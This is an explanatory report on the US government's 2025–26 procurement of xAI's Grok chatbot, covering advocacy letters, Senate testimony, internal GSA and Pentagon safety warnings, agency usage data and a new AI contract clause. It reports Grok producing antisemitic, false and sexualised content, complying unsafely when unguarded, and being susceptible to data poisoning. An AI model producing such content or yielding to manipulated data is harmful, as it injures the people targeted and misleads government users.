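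## The objections, GSA's answers and how much agencies used Grok

Opponents had been asking the government to keep Grok out of federal offices for two months before GSA announced the 42-cent price. Democrats in Congress complained mainly about procedure. In a letter of 25 July, Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch warned GSA that agencies might adopt Grok "without following legally mandated procedures that protect privacy and cybersecurity". They also raised concerns about FedRAMP, though FedScoop noted that AI tools do not inherently have to go through it. FedScoop's story on the letter included no reply from GSA. Around the same time, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, condemned the Pentagon award on the Senate floor, and a group of Jewish Democrats wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary.

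A coalition led by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made the fuller legal case in letters to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for how agencies buy and use AI. The first letter, dated 28 August 2025 and signed by more than 30 organisations, asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use. Grok was back on GSA Advantage by the next morning. The coalition wrote again on 29 October, after the discount agreement, and a third time in February 2026.

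### The coalition's legal argument

The coalition based its argument on an executive order and two OMB memos. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. According to the October letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), agencies may buy only AI systems that are truth-seeking, accurate and ideologically neutral. Memo M-25-21 requires an agency to stop using a system if it cannot properly mitigate the risks, and memo M-25-22 applies the same standards to purchases. The coalition argued that Grok failed these standards because it had produced racist, antisemitic and false content, and that the government should therefore not offer it.

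The coalition asked OMB to suspend Grok's deployment under the agreement until someone had checked it against the memos. It also asked OMB to disclose whether anyone had evaluated Grok under the executive order, to require publication of any safety tests, and to explain how the deal fitted the administration's own rules. The coalition read M-25-21 as requiring GSA to publish its assessment regardless.

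The argument has some gaps. OMB issued both memos in April 2025, three months before the order. As the coalition describes it, the duty to stop using a system depends on risks that an agency cannot mitigate, so a biased answer alone does not trigger it. xAI said it had fixed the July fault, and the letter does not show that such fixes are impossible. The coalition also called the agreement a "multi-year contract granting Grok access to every federal agency", but the agreement set a price at which agencies could order Grok, and an agency that never orders it has nothing to discontinue. The argument would be stronger against an agency that bought Grok and could not show how it had dealt with the risks.

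### What Michael Kratsios told the Senate

The coalition's best-known evidence is the September 2025 testimony of Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios told Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican, that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking and accurate were "pretty harsh". Senator Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, then presented examples of Grok's antisemitism. Kratsios answered, "The examples that you're giving obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate," and added that the president had signed the order to help avoid such behaviour.

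Senator Ed Markey, also a Democrat, showed a post in which Grok described itself as trained to be a conservative alternative. Kratsios replied that the model would violate the order if it "wasn't truth seeking or accurate".

Kratsios condemned specific outputs and agreed that a model that failed the standard would violate the order. In the exchanges the coalition quotes, he never said that Grok was such a model. Public Citizen's *GSA’s Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks*, a statement from the day of the September deal, overstates his testimony by claiming he had said multiple times that Grok violates the order. The October letter more carefully refers to Grok's "outputs", but it still calls the testimony an official acknowledgment that they violated the order. Kratsios described the order as covering the models the government buys, and any chatbot can produce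 a bad answer.

### Whether posts on X prove a breach

Most of the coalition's evidence came from the public bot on X. xAI told House members that the July bug was only in the bot's connection to X. If so, the bot's posts are weak evidence about the product on Carahsoft's contract, which would not normally reply in threads of other people's posts.

They are still good evidence that a few badly chosen instructions could make the underlying model behave this way. They don't establish whether it would do so in an agency's own configuration, and the memos' test of mitigation depends on that.

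In January 2026 a second scandal broadened the case against Grok, which was producing sexualised images of women and children at users' request. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images and that Grok made pictures only in response to requests. J.B. Branch, who works on technology at Public Citizen, discussed the episode in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Branch argued that approval is never permanent, that agencies must reassess a system when new evidence appears, and that suspension is routine risk management which presumes no wrongdoing.

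Branch also answered the complaint that singling out Grok is unfair because every language model has flaws. "Governance is not comparative in that sense," Branch wrote. This reply is weak because every model makes false statements, so an accuracy standard that ignored how other models perform could exclude all of them. Branch could have made a stronger case by citing the government reviewers who had compared Grok with its rivals and found it worse.

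### The warnings from GSA and the Pentagon

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) gave more details of those reviews on 27 February 2026. A GSA team that studies AI had sent top agency officials a report on Grok's safety failures. The team wrote that the failures went beyond rare cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Roughly, this means Grok was too willing to do what users asked when it ran without protective instructions or filters.

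This finding is better evidence for the coalition than the posts, because it comes from government staff who were assessing Grok for government use. It also resembles Musk's first diagnosis in July 2025, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". But the finding concerns an "unguarded" Grok, and a model that is unsafe without safeguards can be acceptable with them. It is therefore compatible with GSA's decision in September 2025 to allow Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. GSA could settle much of the argument by publishing how Grok performed with and without safeguards, which makes the coalition's request for the test results more persuasive than its request for a ban.

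The Journal's sources gave safety as the main reason Grok was still missing from USAi. In the weeks before the story, officials were told to put xAI's logo on the platform. They did, but the site still offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta. GSA was advertising Grok to other agencies at 42 cents while withholding it from the federal staff who used USAi.

Josh Gruenbaum, responding for GSA, said the agency rigorously evaluated models through an internal review, and in this case "we followed established procedures and maintain our determination to keep it on schedule". That is hard to reconcile with Gruenbaum's August 2025 email, which cited the White House but mentioned no review. Both statements could be accurate, since the schedule's ordinary procedures never included a test of a chatbot's behaviour.

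Officials elsewhere had similar doubts. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had stepped down two weeks earlier, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. His team had circulated memos on Grok's safety problems. People who had reviewed Grok for the government called it more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts a system with manipulated data. The National Security Agency had also found security concerns particular to Grok in a classified review of several models in November 2024, but it examined an older version than those GSA listed. According to the Journal, officials did find Grok useful in war games because it was good at imitating an adversary.

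The Pentagon went ahead anyway, and its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department was excited to have xAI on board. Public Citizen responded the same day with *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, in which Branch accused the administration of pushing Grok into classified systems despite the warning signs. In March Warren asked Hegseth for the agreement that allowed Grok into those systems and asked whether the department had tested Grok as it would any other acquisition.

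### GSA's open removal of Anthropic

On the day of the Journal's story, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the schedule, citing Trump's directive that agencies "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". In a statement, GSA's head, Edward Forst, rejected attempts to "politicize" national security work. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its model Claude in all lawful scenarios, a term xAI had accepted, according to the Journal. Anthropic's rules prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance.

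After Anthropic sued, a federal court in California paused the directive on 26 March, and the government appealed on 2 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The next day GSA withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's products, 35 days after removing them. In August a judge ruled that the administration had punished Anthropic for protected speech and permanently barred it from enforcing the rules meant to cut the company off, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that by late October GSA had announced a new discount on Claude, although Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon continued.

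GSA could evidently announce a removal and its reason within a day, so it chose to stay silent about Grok in August 2025. The open announcement also put the government's reason on record, which made the decision easier to contest. GSA gave no official reason for removing Grok, so xAI, its critics and other agencies had none to dispute.

The president publicly ordered Anthropic's removal, while no comparable order for Grok's removal has surfaced. Still, the White House was involved in both cases, and GSA did not publicly cite a model's test performance as a reason for removing or restoring it in either one.

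### How much agencies used Grok

The best figures come from the inventories of AI uses that federal agencies report to OMB. The 2025 inventories contain more than 400 publicly identified uses that name a vendor, and only three involve Grok or xAI, according to Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, published in May 2026, after SpaceX had absorbed xAI. Reuters counted 234 uses based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's Gemini and other Alphabet products, and 26 for Claude.

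Grok therefore accounted for less than 1% of the uses with a named vendor. The OpenAI total includes Microsoft Copilot, which many agencies could add to software they already had, so Gemini and Claude are fairer comparisons. Each still had at least eight times as many entries as Grok.

The inventory has serious limits:

- It leaves out the Pentagon and typically omits national security uses.
- Many agencies left the vendor's name blank, and they differed over what counts as a use.
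- An entry may cover a handful of people or a whole department, so three entries do not reveal how many employees used Grok.
- The records are for 2025, and the 42-cent offer existed only for the last few months of that year.

The three entries Reuters counted were limited tests or pilots at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and at the Election Assistance Commission. Reuters also found that the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services used Grok to draft documents and social media posts. Those uses appear in a different part of the inventory and do not seem to be among the three, so the count probably slightly understates how much agencies used Grok.

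Interviews gave a similar picture. In April xAI lost a bid to build a Grok-based product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter said it lost because the chatbot had not met the department's requirements. Three technology staff at the Department of Agriculture, which was sponsoring Grok's security review, did not know of anyone using the chatbot. A Pentagon source said engineers at its research agency, DARPA, preferred Gemini and Claude, partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

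Safety worries probably explain only part of agencies' low use of Grok. Netskope, which monitors how its corporate customers connect to AI services, told Reuters that Grok's share of business users had fallen from five in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Those companies do not answer to OMB or read GSA's internal reports, yet few of their users chose Grok either. For agencies, a near-zero price was not enough to overcome Grok's weak reputation and strong competitors.

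Rivals' own figures support the same conclusion, though they measure different things. OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports about 500 federal, state and local organisations using Claude, and roughly 20-fold growth in a year at federal civilian agencies. The employees OpenAI counted may not all use ChatGPT, and Anthropic chose which growth figures to publish.

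If Grok has a large federal user base by now, it is most likely in the military, where the inventory would not record it. In May xAI was one of seven companies to deploy on the Pentagon's classified networks. On 31 August Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Six months earlier, Parnell had promised that Grok would arrive there "in the very near future".

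### Grok's position in late 2026

xAI began to seek FedRAMP High authorisation in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* describes this as part of an effort to expand Grok's use across agencies. The company must meet more than 400 security controls and pass an outside assessment, according to FedScoop's *xAI is working to get Grok approved for wider government use*. That spring FedRAMP listed "Grok for Government" on its marketplace with zero authorisations. This did not stop sales, because GSA tells buyers that a cloud provider must either have the authorisation or be in the process of obtaining it.

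USAi stopped being free in September 2026, and agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use. In return, GSA handles acquisition and testing, which its AI architecture lead, Ryan Palmer, called "boring" work (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). Nothing published since February 2026 appears to settle whether Grok has joined the platform. If it hasn't, an agency that wants Grok must do more of the acquisition and testing itself.

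Reports that Grok runs America.gov, the government's new AI website, rest on weak evidence. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026) cites only a post that Musk had reshared on X, which said Grok was "helping power" the site. The outlet went further and called Grok "the engine" behind it. The government has not confirmed even the weaker claim, which comes from Musk's supporters.

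GSA's new contract clause for AI matters more for any repeat of the 2025 episode. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause took effect on 19 October, though officers could use it sooner. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must give notice within seven days of a change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards.

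The right to test would benefit Grok's buyers, since the June 2025 customer agreement prohibited using tools to benchmark the service. The notice period would have done little about the July posts, because xAI's faulty instructions were live for 16 hours and a contractor could report such a change to an agency's product nearly a week after fixing it. The clause also doesn't automatically cover Grok, because officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts and Carahsoft's contract dates from 2018.

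The clause also drops most references to the "unbiased AI principles", on which the coalition had based much of its case, though the executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow them. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried about a remaining phrase that lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Officials could use it to reject a vendor whose content they disliked, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

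As of 25 November, GSA had listed no renewal of the 42-cent offer. This is weak evidence of its plans, because GSA tends to settle these deals late. It announced OpenAI's new terms 20 days before the old ones ran out, and Anthropic's in the last week of an extension. In late October, GSA had not announced a successor to Google's offer, which was due to end on 15 November, but it then extended the offer to February.
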